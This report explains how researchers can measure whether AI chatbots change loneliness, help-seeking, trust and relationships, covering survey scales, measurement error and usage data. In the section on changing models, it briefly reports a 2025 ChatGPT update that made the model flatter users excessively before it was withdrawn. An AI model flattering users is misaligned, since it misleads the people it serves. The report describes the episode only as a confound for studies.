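# How to measure whether AI chatbots are changing human social behavior

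## What it means for a population's social behavior to change

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. People use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, mostly for information, writing and practical tasks. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or Character.AI, offer company, friendship or romance. The two categories overlap, since anyone can ask ChatGPT for comfort or marriage advice. "Social use" here means talking to any chatbot for company, emotional support or personal advice.

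A population's social behavior includes how often people see one another, whom they ask for help, how far they trust strangers and whether they form couples. We also include loneliness, the feeling of having less or worse company than one wants, because it often follows from these. A population-level shift is a change in the average of any of these, or in how much people differ, across a whole society, including people who never use a chatbot. We don't yet know whether chatbots are causing such a shift, largely because of timing.

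OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The share of US adults who had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), though the question's wording changed slightly in the last year. An OpenAI product head put ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

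Social life was already changing before AI chatbots came into wide use. Across 21 European countries, the share of people who met friends in person every day fell from 21% in 2006 to 12% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Trends in social connections*. The share of Americans who say that "most people can be trusted" fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was still 34% in 2023–24. In *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) list political polarization, inequality, the decline of religion and more time at home among the possible reasons, but cannot say which of them mattered. Loneliness rose and fell with the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Daily Loneliness Afflicts One in Five in U.S*, James and Witters report that the share of American adults who felt lonely for much of the day peaked at 25%, fell to 17 or 18%, and then rose to 20%.

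Partnership trends have varied by period and country. The share of American adults living without a spouse or partner rose for about 20 years to 44% in 2019, then fell to 42% in 2023, according to the Pew Research Center's *Share of U.S. adults living without a romantic partner has ticked down*. In the Netherlands, the share with no long-term partner rose from 27% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, according to DutchNews' *More Dutch adults are single or living apart, says CBS* (2026). A rise in loneliness after 2022 would therefore prove little on its own about the effect of chatbots. No change in loneliness would also prove little, because chatbots could be increasing it while the end of the pandemic was reducing it.

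### A conversation, a user, a society

Arguments about chatbots and loneliness often conflate three questions. Does a conversation leave someone feeling better or worse that day? Is that person lonelier, or less inclined to see friends, after months of regular use? What happens to everyone's social life, including non-users', once a large part of a society uses chatbots?

Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied how warm and personal it was. Straight after a conversation, people with the warmer versions were in a slightly better mood, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. At the end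 of the month, the researchers found no difference between the two groups in emotional or social health. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) raises the concern that a chatbot that affirms its users and asks for nothing back may make human relationships feel like hard work by comparison, so that after many pleasant conversations users withdraw from other people.

The answers can even have opposite signs. Suppose a town consists of 50 pairs of friends, all equally lonely on a scale from 0 to 10. In each pair, one friend starts using a chatbot and the other never does. On a bad evening, the user talks to the chatbot instead of calling the friend, and feels 1 point less lonely for the rest of the night. Six months later, the user's everyday loneliness has fallen by 0.2 points because the chatbot is always available. The friend, who now gets fewer calls, is 0.5 points lonelier.

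Every conversation helped and every user gained, yet average loneliness in the town has risen by 0.15 points. A researcher who compared users with non-users at this stage would greatly overestimate the benefit. Users would be 0.7 points less lonely than non-users, but most of that gap would come from the harm to users' friends.

Using a chatbot can also make someone feel worse at first but improve their relationships later. Someone who spends an evening rehearsing an apology with a chatbot may go to bed upset, but deliver the apology the next day and have a better friendship by spring, which benefits the friend too.

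Spillovers, meaning effects on people other than the user, are the least studied part of the subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, argue that when users turn their attention from family and friends to a chatbot, the family and friends lose company and support too. This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues surveyed only people who had used Character.AI, so they could not observe whether it happens.

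### Reading an effect

Researchers measure loneliness on many scales, so they express effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare results. A standard deviation describes how much people's scores vary. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire average 40 with an SD of 10 and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 30 and 50. An effect of 0.10 SD is then 1 point.

In one of the main results in the field, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Their paper, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reports that the users' loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to a comparison group. This is a small change for one person. Someone lonelier than 50 people in 100 would become lonelier than 46. The change matters more across a whole population. If everyone's loneliness fell by 0.10 SD, the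 share of people above the line that used to mark the loneliest 10% would drop to about 8.4%.

About 24% of American adults use a chatbot daily, according to the Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). If chatbots raised those people's loneliness by 0.10 SD and did not affect anyone else, the national average would rise by about 0.024 SD, which few surveys could detect.

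Any estimate from a sample depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true effect. In the British trial, people with the warmer chatbots ended up 0.04 standard deviations (SD) higher in social health than the other group, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. That interval is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a very small harm, so the result doesn't prove that warmth had no effect. Because both groups had a chatbot, the comparison measures the effect of a warmer chatbot rather than the effect of having one at all.

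A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for errors such as comparing the wrong people. When Zhang and colleagues questioned 439 people a year after first surveying them as Character.AI users, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (0.17 SD less for each 1 SD more use). Chatbots may have displaced that time, or people whose friends had drifted away may have turned to a chatbot afterwards, which would be reverse causation (the outcome drives the use). Because both measures came from the same follow-up survey, the result doesn't show which change came first.

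A third factor could also cause both, which is called confounding. Someone who starts working nights might see friends less often and use a chatbot to fill empty hours, so the two would go together even if neither influenced the other. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the chatbot, but researchers can adjust only for what the survey asked about.

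Random assignment avoids both problems. If chance decides who uses a chatbot, neither loneliness nor night shifts can affect who does. The groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the chatbot or from chance. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for a single day.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as randomization. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites an earlier trial by Fang and colleagues in which participants grew less lonely and socialized less, whichever version of the chatbot they had. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, its results can't rule out that the same changes were happening in the whole population.

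Even a well-run trial of this kind measures effects only on individual users. While Zhao and colleagues' participants went without AI, their friends and coworkers kept using it. A society in which nobody had a chatbot might look quite different.

### Five ways it could work

Researchers have proposed several ways chatbots might change social life. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), which sets out the plan for a French trial, includes some that are directly opposed. These mechanisms matter for measurement because each has different observable effects.

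The most hopeful possibility is that chatbots support people. A chatbot is available at any hour and can help a person put a worry into words. If support is the main effect, loneliness and low mood should fall while contact with other people holds steady or grows, since someone who copes better may find company easier. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports some short-term benefits for loneliness, anxiety and stress. But the results were mixed, and many came from structured programs, which are quite different from how most people use chatbots.

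The same conversations could have the opposite effect through rumination, because going over a problem every day may prolong the distress it causes. Mood should then worsen among people who discuss personal matters but not among those who discuss something else, even if both groups see as many friends as before. Kirk and colleagues could test this because they also assigned the topic at random. After a month, people who had talked about emotional matters were 0.06 SD worse off in emotional health than people who had talked about politics, but no worse off than a separate group who had spoken to the chatbot only once. The political conversations may have helped while the emotional ones had no effect, but people were not randomly assigned to either the month-long study or the single conversation.

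Rehearsal means practicing with a chatbot for interactions with people. If it works, people should have more or better contact with others, and friends who never use a chatbot should notice the improvement. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 Americans comfort an AI that played someone in trouble. Those who received advice from an AI coach between conversations became better at drawing the other party out, acknowledging feelings and showing that they had understood. They improved by 0.46 to 0.59 SD compared with people who received no advice, which is a large effect for this field. But they were still comforting an AI, and whether the skill carries over to comforting people is unknown. Vannoy and colleagues do describe one experiment in which students who discussed good social interactions with an AI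 reported more human contact the next day.

Displacement usually means chatbot use taking the place of contact with people. It can happen because chatbot use leaves less time for other people. If time is the cause, the heaviest users should lose the most contact and gain the most from stopping. Chatbots could also increase contact by helping people finish work sooner and freeing their evenings. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours when people gave up AI, which gives that possibility little support.

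The other way is through small requests for help. A man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken doesn't call his mother to ask, so they miss the chance to talk about other things too. The loss depends on how many favors people stop asking for, even if they spend only a few minutes with the chatbot. It should affect the people who would have been asked, like the mother, as well as users who never talk to a chatbot for company. Because most use of general-purpose assistants is practical, this could be the widest-reaching of the five mechanisms.

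Some of Zhao and colleagues' findings fit this account. About 84% of their participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and loneliness still fell when they stopped. The drop was unrelated to how many minutes a day people had used it, but it was larger among those who had had an account for longer. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Another 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, so time may also matter. Participants estimated their own minutes of use, and errors in those estimates could easily hide a real link between time spent and the drop in loneliness.

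Several mechanisms can work at once in the same person. Support could lower loneliness by as much as displacement raises it, and a study that measured only loneliness would then find no change.

### The tasks of measurement

Researchers therefore start by choosing outcomes, which means working out which questions about loneliness, help-seeking, trust and relationships would detect a change. They then need records of chatbot use, which companies hold, because people remember their own use poorly. Researchers can then compare users with non-users, but they have to deal with confounding, since the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcomes. Following the same people for months or years helps establish whether the chatbot use or the change in behavior came first.

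Experiments change chatbot use directly, either by assigning people to talk to a chatbot or by paying existing users to stop. Researchers have to study whole communities to learn how chatbots affect non-users, ideally where a ban or staggered launch changed access in some places but not others. Most people who ask whether chatbots are changing social behavior have national trends in mind, but these are the hardest evidence to attribute to any one cause. Social media researchers have already used nearly all of these methods, over a longer period, and their results give some idea of how reliable each one is.

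## Choosing measures of loneliness, help-seeking, trust and relationships

Researchers studying chatbots measure loneliness more often than help-seeking, trust or relationships, and loneliness has the best-tested scales. Because loneliness is a feeling, researchers have to ask people about it, and how they ask affects the answer.

### Loneliness

The most common questionnaire is the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. It has 20 statements, such as "I feel left out" and "There are people I can talk to". Respondents mark how often each one applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for the positive statements and add up all the scores, so totals run from 20 to 80.

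Twenty statements are too many for a telephone interview, so Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) cut them to three questions in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*. These ask how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from other people. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, and the scores are added to give a total from 3 to 9. Many researchers call this the UCLA-3, although its proper name is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale.

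Multiplying an effect in standard deviations (SD) by a published SD converts it to points on this scale. Hughes and colleagues found a mean of 3.89 and an SD of 1.34 among 2,182 older Americans, so an effect of 0.10 SD is 0.10 × 1.34 = 0.134 points. The average would rise by about that much if 13 people in every 100 moved up one step on one question, say from "hardly ever" to "some of the time", and the rest answered as before. The *Validation study of the Croatian version of the Three-Item Loneliness Scale* reports an SD of 1.83, which makes 0.10 SD equal to 0.18 points, or 18 people in 100 moving up one step. Two studies can thus report the same effect in SD for changes of different sizes, which is a good reason to publish the points as well.

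Most people score near the bottom of the scale. In *Single-item versus scale*, Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey of middle-aged and older Canadians in which about 59% had the minimum score of 3. Because these people's scores could not fall, the scale would not detect chatbots easing a mild loneliness they felt only now and then. It could still detect an increase in loneliness.

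Random noise in people's answers also makes effects harder to detect. Researchers usually gauge a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the different items agree more closely. Hughes and colleagues found an alpha of 0.72 for the three questions. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of eight leading scales by Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022), gives an average of 0.87 for the longer UCLA scale. Noise widens the spread of scores, so a real effect looks smaller in SD. If chatbots lowered true loneliness by 0.10 SD, a scale with a reliability of 0.72 would show a drop of about 0.10 × √0.72 = 0.085 SD. Researchers using the three questions would need about 21% more participants than those using the longer scale to have the same chance of detecting the drop (0.87 ÷ 0.72 = 1.21).

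The longer scales have faults too. Maes and colleagues judged that two of the 20 statements in the UCLA scale, "I am an outgoing person" and "I am unhappy being so withdrawn", don't measure loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a month-long chatbot trial, used an eight-item version that includes both, so they make up a quarter of its loneliness score. If practicing with a chatbot made shy people more outgoing, that score would improve even if they felt as lonely as before.

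None of the UCLA questions contains the word "lonely". Researchers can instead ask directly, "How often do you feel lonely?" This takes one question, but some people are reluctant to admit to loneliness. In a large UK household survey, the direct question identified 9% of people as lonely, while indirect questions identified 13%, according to the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely*. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* notes that men report less loneliness than women when asked directly, but that the gap disappears or reverses with indirect questions.

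The two methods can classify different people as lonely even when their totals are similar. Chamberlain and colleagues classed 24% of the Canadians in their sample as lonely by the single question and 23% by the three-item scale, but only 14% were lonely by both, and 19% were lonely by just one. The result of one panel study of chatbot users, which we discuss later, depended on which loneliness measure was used. In *Measuring loneliness* (2018), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends using all four questions and putting the direct one last, because its tests gave different results when the direct question came first.

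The reported share of people who are lonely also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* reports that researchers using the three-item scale most often count people as lonely if they score above 4 or above 6. Chamberlain and colleagues classed a score of 6 or more as severe loneliness, which includes anyone who answers "some of the time" to all three questions. Reporting an average score avoids the need for a cutoff but can hide a change confined to the loneliest people, so researchers should report the distribution too.

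Official statistics don't all use the same scale either, which makes loneliness harder to compare across the UK's nations. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Loneliness harmonised standard*, Wales uses the De Jong Gierveld scale, a Dutch questionnaire with statements such as "I miss having people around", and Scotland has adopted a question from the European Social Survey.

### Being alone, and time with other people

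Marital status and living arrangements are poor guides to whether someone is lonely. Hughes and colleagues found that these and other signs of isolation were all related to loneliness in the expected direction, but none accounted for more than 5% of the variation in loneliness scores. In the Canadian survey, 39% of those who were lonely by both measures had a spouse or partner. Chatbots could therefore make people feel less lonely while they see less of their friends, and researchers would only notice if they measured both loneliness and contact with friends.

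Some survey questions confuse loneliness with being alone. *Screening for loneliness in representative population samples* (Reinwarth, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) tested a one-item loneliness measure for German surveys that reads "I am frequently alone/have few contacts". Someone who sees few people but chats to Replika every evening could agree with it without feeling lonely.

The Lubben Social Network Scale is a common measure of social contact. In its six-item form, people count the relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, those they can talk to about private matters and those they could call on for help. They then do the same for friends. Each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more), so totals run from 0 to 30. The scale captures the size of a person's circle better than how much contact they have with it. A monthly phone call counts as much as dinner together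 every night. The score can also stay the same when a person goes from eight friends to five, because "five to eight" is a single answer.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) shortened this scale to its two questions about private matters, on which companion chatbot users averaged 5.73 out of 12. These questions measure how many people users can confide in, but not how often they see anyone.

Counting specific events measures behavior more directly. In their French trial, Fréget and colleagues planned to ask how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days, and how many times they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. Most people can remember a week of dinners fairly well. But people who live with family rarely dine alone, even if they see few friends, and whether people eat lunch alone depends heavily on whether they work from home. Zhang and colleagues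 instead asked Character.AI users how much time they spent with others in person, which covers more of the day but leaves out phone calls.

Researchers can also ask participants each evening how many people they talked to that day, and for how long. Daily reports rely less on memory and can show a drop in contact within days. But a chat with a cashier may count the same as one with a close friend unless the researchers also ask who each person was. Keeping a count may also prompt people to socialize more. Statistical agencies run larger time-use diaries, which are more useful for following national trends.

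Asking people how the chatbot has affected their social lives is less informative. In the Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, participants rated the social impact of their daily chats or, in the comparison group, of daily word games. Such ratings measure what people believe the effect was, but nobody can observe how their month would have gone without the activity. The ratings also have no baseline, because participants can't rate an activity they haven't begun.

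Combining loneliness and contact into one score can hide an effect. Kirk and colleagues used an eight-item UCLA scale and the six-item Lubben scale, found that scores on the two were correlated, and merged them into the "social health" score that did not differ between warmer and colder chatbots. If the warmer chatbots had eased loneliness and reduced contact by similar amounts, the merged score could still have shown no difference. The correlation was a statistical reason to merge the scales, but displacement is the one theory under which loneliness and contact should both decrease. Reporting each scale separately as well would take little extra work.

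### Help-seeking

Help-seeking means turning to someone for advice, comfort or practical help. Informal help comes from friends, family and coworkers, and professional help comes from doctors, therapists or helplines. Researchers need to measure the two separately because chatbots could increase one and reduce the other. For example, a man with chest pains might ask a chatbot about them instead of calling his sister, and the chatbot might persuade him to see a doctor.

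Psychologists often measure intentions to seek help with the General Help-Seeking Questionnaire, in which people rate how likely they would be to take a problem to a partner, friend, parent, doctor or other source of help. A companion questionnaire covers whom they went to in recent weeks. Intentions are easier to collect because everyone can answer, including people who had no problems in that period. But people who intend to call a friend may use a chatbot instead when a problem comes up late at night, because it is easier.

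Much of the research on chatbots measures only attitudes. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people how comfortable they would be consulting an acquaintance, an expert, a friend or an AI chatbot about personal issues. Asking about all four is useful because comfort with chatbots can rise without comfort with friends falling. But the chatbot item referred to chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini before the study, and to the chatbot participants had used for the past five days afterwards. A rise in comfort with chatbots could therefore reflect familiarity with one chatbot rather than a new attitude toward chatbots in general.

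Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used a measure closer to behavior. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human listener, then assigned the listener at random. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it afterward, regardless of their first choice. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when they turned personal.

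This is good evidence that preferences can change, but weaker evidence about friendships. The human listener in the experiments was a stranger recruited for the study, and choosing an AI over a stranger takes nothing away from a friend. If a question makes people choose between an AI and a human, any gain for AI is automatically a loss for humans. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by also having participants rate each option separately.

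To measure behavior, researchers have to ask about a particular occasion. The sample questions in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, separate people who have ever turned to a chatbot about their mental health from those who would consider it. Users also explain why they chose a chatbot over another resource. But asking whether someone has "ever" used one is a poor way to measure change, because the answer can't go from yes back to no. It would be better to ask people about the last problem they had in the past two weeks, whom they told about it and in what order, and whom they would have told without a chatbot.

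These questionnaires concern emotional or health problems, and nearly all omit the small favors described earlier, such as asking one's mother how to roast a chicken. Researchers could fill this gap by asking the people who receive such requests, "How many people asked you for advice or help this week?" Answers from people who never use a chatbot would reveal a drop in requests that chatbot users might not notice. For professional help, researchers can check surveys against service records, discussed further under national trends.

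### Trust

For decades, survey researchers have measured trust by asking, in nearly the same words, whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful" in dealing with people. The question's great advantage is its long record. But because it offers only two answers, people who become slightly warier may not change theirs, and "most people" may mean neighbors to one respondent and strangers in a distant city to another. Some researchers therefore add a scale from 0 to 10, or have participants play a game in which they hand money to a stranger who may or may not return a share.

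Trust also changes slowly. The long American decline described earlier averaged about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A random survey of 3,000 people measures such a percentage with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so even an effect that doubled the rate of decline would take years to detect.

The "trust" that many chatbot studies report is usually trust in AI. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), all four items on the trust scale concern chatbots, for instance whether they are reliable and have integrity. The scale has high internal consistency (alpha = 0.93), but it doesn't measure whether people trust one another. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measures trust in people and trust in AI with separate items: "In general, I tend to trust others" and a statement about trusting AI to give reliable and helpful information.

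Trust in people and trust in chatbots should be measured separately because either could change without the other, or they could move in opposite directions. Someone who gets patient, knowledgeable answers from Claude all day may come to see people as unreliable by comparison. Or a chatbot may talk someone out of a suspicion about a coworker, raising trust in both. Averaging the two measures would hide a fall in trust in people if trust in chatbots rose at the same time.

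### Friendship, dating and marriage

Researchers can measure relationships by counting new friendships, dates, couples moving in together, marriages and separations. Couples often date for a year or more before living together, and longer before marrying. Suppose two people would have met in 2026, moved in together in 2028 and married in 2031, but they never meet because one of them stays at home with a companion chatbot. The effect would not appear in marriage figures until 2031.

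Another reason the share of people with a partner changes slowly is that it includes couples who met decades ago. Take 100 adults, 42 of whom live without a partner. Suppose that in a normal year 4 of the 42 move in with someone and 4 other people separate. If chatbots reduced new partnerships by a tenth, the share without a partner would rise by only 0.4 percentage points in the first year. In a large enough sample, counting new relationships would show the full 10% drop. Counting first dates would too, and could show a change sooner. Useful early questions include "How many new people did you spend time with socially this month?" and "Are you looking for a partner?"

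Relationship satisfaction is a risky substitute because it can only be measured among people who have a partner at the time of the survey, as Fréget and colleagues planned to do. If chatbot use led unhappy couples to separate, average satisfaction among the remaining couples would go up.

Studies of companion chatbots often measure users' relationships with the AI rather than with other people. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), users chose their companion's role from a list that included friend, romantic partner and spouse. Researchers also need to ask whether these users are dating a human, and whether they would like to be.

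### When "someone" includes a chatbot

Many of these questions were written when "someone" could only mean a person. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask whether people have someone they can rely on. The UCLA scale includes "I can find companionship when I want it", and the first question in the version ONS recommends for children is how often they feel they have "no one to talk to". A 12-year-old who talks to Character.AI every night might count the chatbot and honestly answer "hardly ever".

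Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the child feels less lonely, the lower loneliness score is correct, whatever the cause. But if the aim is to measure support from people, the answer is misleading. Suppose 85% of a population say they have someone to rely on, and a year later 88% do. If 5% of the population now answer yes with only a chatbot in mind, the share with a person to rely on has fallen 2 points to 83%, even though the survey shows a 3-point rise.

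Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because a trial can change how participants understand the question. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate their chatbot from 0 (tool) to 100 (friend). People with warmer versions rated it about 14 points higher than those with colder versions, though the average was still on the tool side. If some people in the warmer group then counted the chatbot as someone to turn to, that group would look better supported even if their human relationships hadn't changed.

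The simplest test is to randomize the wording. Half the respondents get the usual question about "someone", and the other half get "a person, not counting AI chatbots". In the example above, 88% of the first group and 83% of the second would say yes. With 2,000 people in each half, researchers could estimate that 5-point gap to within about 2 points. Repeating the test each year, separately for users and non-users, would show whether the meaning of "someone" is changing. Mentioning chatbots might affect how people answer, so researchers could also ask everyone the usual question, then "Who did you have in mind?"

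Researchers could start more cheaply by interviewing regular chatbot users of all ages about how they understand the ONS loneliness questions, as ONS did with children before recommending the questions. The UK government's *evidence gaps table summaries* include, as an open question, how far people of different ages understand the ONS measure in the same way. Because age and chatbot use are correlated, a difference in how generations understand the questions could easily be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

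Researchers can also run a statistical check for measurement invariance. They first test whether each item tracks loneliness equally strongly in two groups, or in the same group at two times (metric invariance). They then test whether equally lonely people in each group give the same answers on average (scalar invariance). Without scalar invariance, it makes little sense to compare the groups' average scores. Suppose chatbot users and non-users feel left out and isolated equally often, but users are much less likely to say that they lack companionship. The check would flag the companionship item, but it couldn't show whether users understand the word differently or whether chatbots give them companionship without making them feel less left out or isolated. If equally lonely users and non-users answered every item differently, the check might miss the problem, because the pattern would look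 like a real difference in loneliness.

Some scales do better on these tests than others. Maes and colleagues report that the UCLA scale failed even the metric test over two weeks in a Canadian sample. The De Jong Gierveld scale passed the scalar test over two weeks in Canada and, in a six-item version, over nine years in the Netherlands, which makes it attractive for long studies. But the full scale includes "There is always someone I can talk to about my day-to-day problems", and chatbot use is especially likely to affect how people answer that item.

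### The least-studied outcomes

Research on chatbots has paid the least attention to trust in other people and new relationships. Even the French trial, planned for 10,000 people and with unusually thorough questions on social life, includes neither the standard trust question nor a count of new friends or partners among its outcomes. The trust question takes only a few seconds, so researchers more likely leave these measures out because trust and partnerships change too slowly for a trial that lasts a month. Actual requests for informal help are the next least studied, since most of the evidence on help-seeking concerns what people prefer or intend to do.

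## Measuring chatbot use and getting access to the records

Once researchers can measure loneliness or contact with friends, they need to know who uses chatbots, how much and for what. Most researchers ask people about their use, because this costs little and covers every product at once. Chatbot companies have far more exact records, but outsiders can see only parts of them.

### What to record

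Researchers usually measure chatbot use in minutes or messages a day. They also need to know what people use the chatbot for, because one person may spend half an hour fixing a spreadsheet while another spends it talking about a quarrel he had with his wife.

Researchers also need to know when each person started using chatbots, because social habits change slowly. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, how long someone had had an account predicted the drop in loneliness better than daily minutes of use did. A study that recorded only current use would have missed this.

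The last thing to record is which product people use and whether they type or speak to it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and used a language model to label each exchange by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. People treated it as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of other exchanges. Speaking may invite more personal talk, or people who want company may prefer to speak.

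### How many people use chatbots socially

Estimates of social use run from about 2% to more than 70%, mostly because researchers count different things.

The largest recent survey is by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Between May and August 2026, they questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the 33% both as young people who had used AI as a companion and as those who "had an AI companion". The second description suggests a lasting relationship, but the first could include a teenager who chatted with Gemini once out of boredom.

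*A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (The Star, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit. More than 7 in 10 had tried an AI companion, and about a third used one for purposes such as friendship, romance, emotional support or practicing conversation. About a third had also discussed something important with an AI instead of a person, but this doesn't establish the preference claimed in the headline, because someone can do that once and still prefer people.

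Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University. In May 2026, the center surveyed 1,000 of these social users and found that 11% would rather talk to the AI than to friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family. The group that prefers AI is therefore about 3% of American adults online (0.27 × 0.11).

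OpenAI's figure is much lower. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to sort 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, as Zhao and colleagues report, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing.

These results are compatible, because the surveys count people and OpenAI counted messages. Suppose all users sent the same number of messages. If 27% of them devoted 7% of their messages to personal matters, and nobody else sent any on that subject, personal matters would make up 1.9% of all messages (0.27 × 0.07 = 0.019). The share of people better indicates how many could be affected by social use. Neither figure covers messages that ask a chatbot for small favors people would otherwise have asked of one another. Those messages would mostly fall under practical guidance,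 the largest category.

Survey questions that cover a fixed period would make trends easier to follow, for example, "On how many of the past seven days did you talk to an AI chatbot for company or about something personal?"

### What errors in reported use do to an estimate

People don't know exactly how long they spend with a chatbot, so they guess. If their errors are random, a study will class some light users as heavy users and vice versa. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured difference in their loneliness is smaller than the real one.

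The size of the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

observed slope = true slope × reliability

The slope is the change in loneliness that goes with each extra minute of use. Reliability here is the variance (the SD squared) of people's true use divided by the variance of their reported use. Suppose true use and the errors in reported use each have an SD of 20 minutes a day. Reliability is then 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = 0.5. If every extra 20 minutes a day really goes with 0.10 SD more loneliness, researchers will on average find 0.05 SD. They will also need twice as many participants to detect it.

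Noise in the measure of chatbot use flattens the estimated slope between use and loneliness. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias. Noise in loneliness scores is less harmful because, on average, it doesn't change the estimated effect in points.

The reliability of self-reported use may be well below 0.5. Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared self-reported digital media use, mostly on phones, with logs, and found an average correlation of 0.38. If the logs are accurate and the errors random, reliability is the square of that correlation, about 0.14. A true effect of 0.10 SD would then appear as about 0.014 SD, too small for almost any study to detect. Chatbot users may estimate their use more or less accurately than phone users.

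Researchers can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the estimate by the reliability of self-reported use, if they know it. To find the reliability, they could compare self-reports with real records for a few hundred participants. The correction also widens the interval around the estimate. With a reliability of 0.5, an estimate of 0.05 SD with an interval from 0.01 to 0.09 becomes 0.10 SD with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18.

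The rule fails when the errors aren't random. Karnam and colleagues cite evidence that people systematically underreport their AI use because they worry about how it looks. If everyone reported exactly half their minutes, the slope per reported minute would be twice the true one. The errors could even reverse the result if lonely people were more embarrassed than others. Suppose lonely people use chatbots for 40 minutes a day and other people for 30. If the lonely people reported only half their use and the others reported all of it, researchers would compare 20 minutes with 30 and wrongly conclude that lonely people use chatbots less.

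### Changing models and disappearing non-users

Researchers also have to account for chatbots changing during a study. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A month-long study of ChatGPT spanning the update would have combined data from at least two versions of the chatbot.

Slower changes in a chatbot are easier to miss. Karnam and colleagues looked for human-like language in ChatGPT's messages, such as expressions of sympathy or "I am glad". The share of messages containing it rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% in late 2025, when their data ended. Users' tendency to treat ChatGPT as human barely changed. Over the whole period, the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing rose from about 11% to almost 50%. An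 hour with ChatGPT in 2023 was therefore a different experience from an hour in 2025, so an effect found in one year may not hold in the next.

Researchers who run their own copy of an open model can keep it fixed. Those who study a commercial product can at least record which model each person used on each date. ChatGPT's export file includes the model and the date.

Non-users to compare with users are also getting harder to find. Since 82% of Gallup's young respondents had looked something up with AI, at most 18% had never used it, and people who still avoid it at that age are probably unusual in other ways. Some who say they have never used it may read the AI summaries above their search results every day. If 30% of the supposed non-users actually use chatbots as much as the users do, a true difference of 0.10 SD would be measured as 0.07 SD.

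Light users are a more practical comparison group. Gault reports that nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. Comparing light and heavy users can show what more use does, but not what would happen without chatbots.

### What the companies can see

OpenAI and Anthropic can study conversations across all their users. To protect privacy, they use a language model to label the conversations, and they publish only totals.

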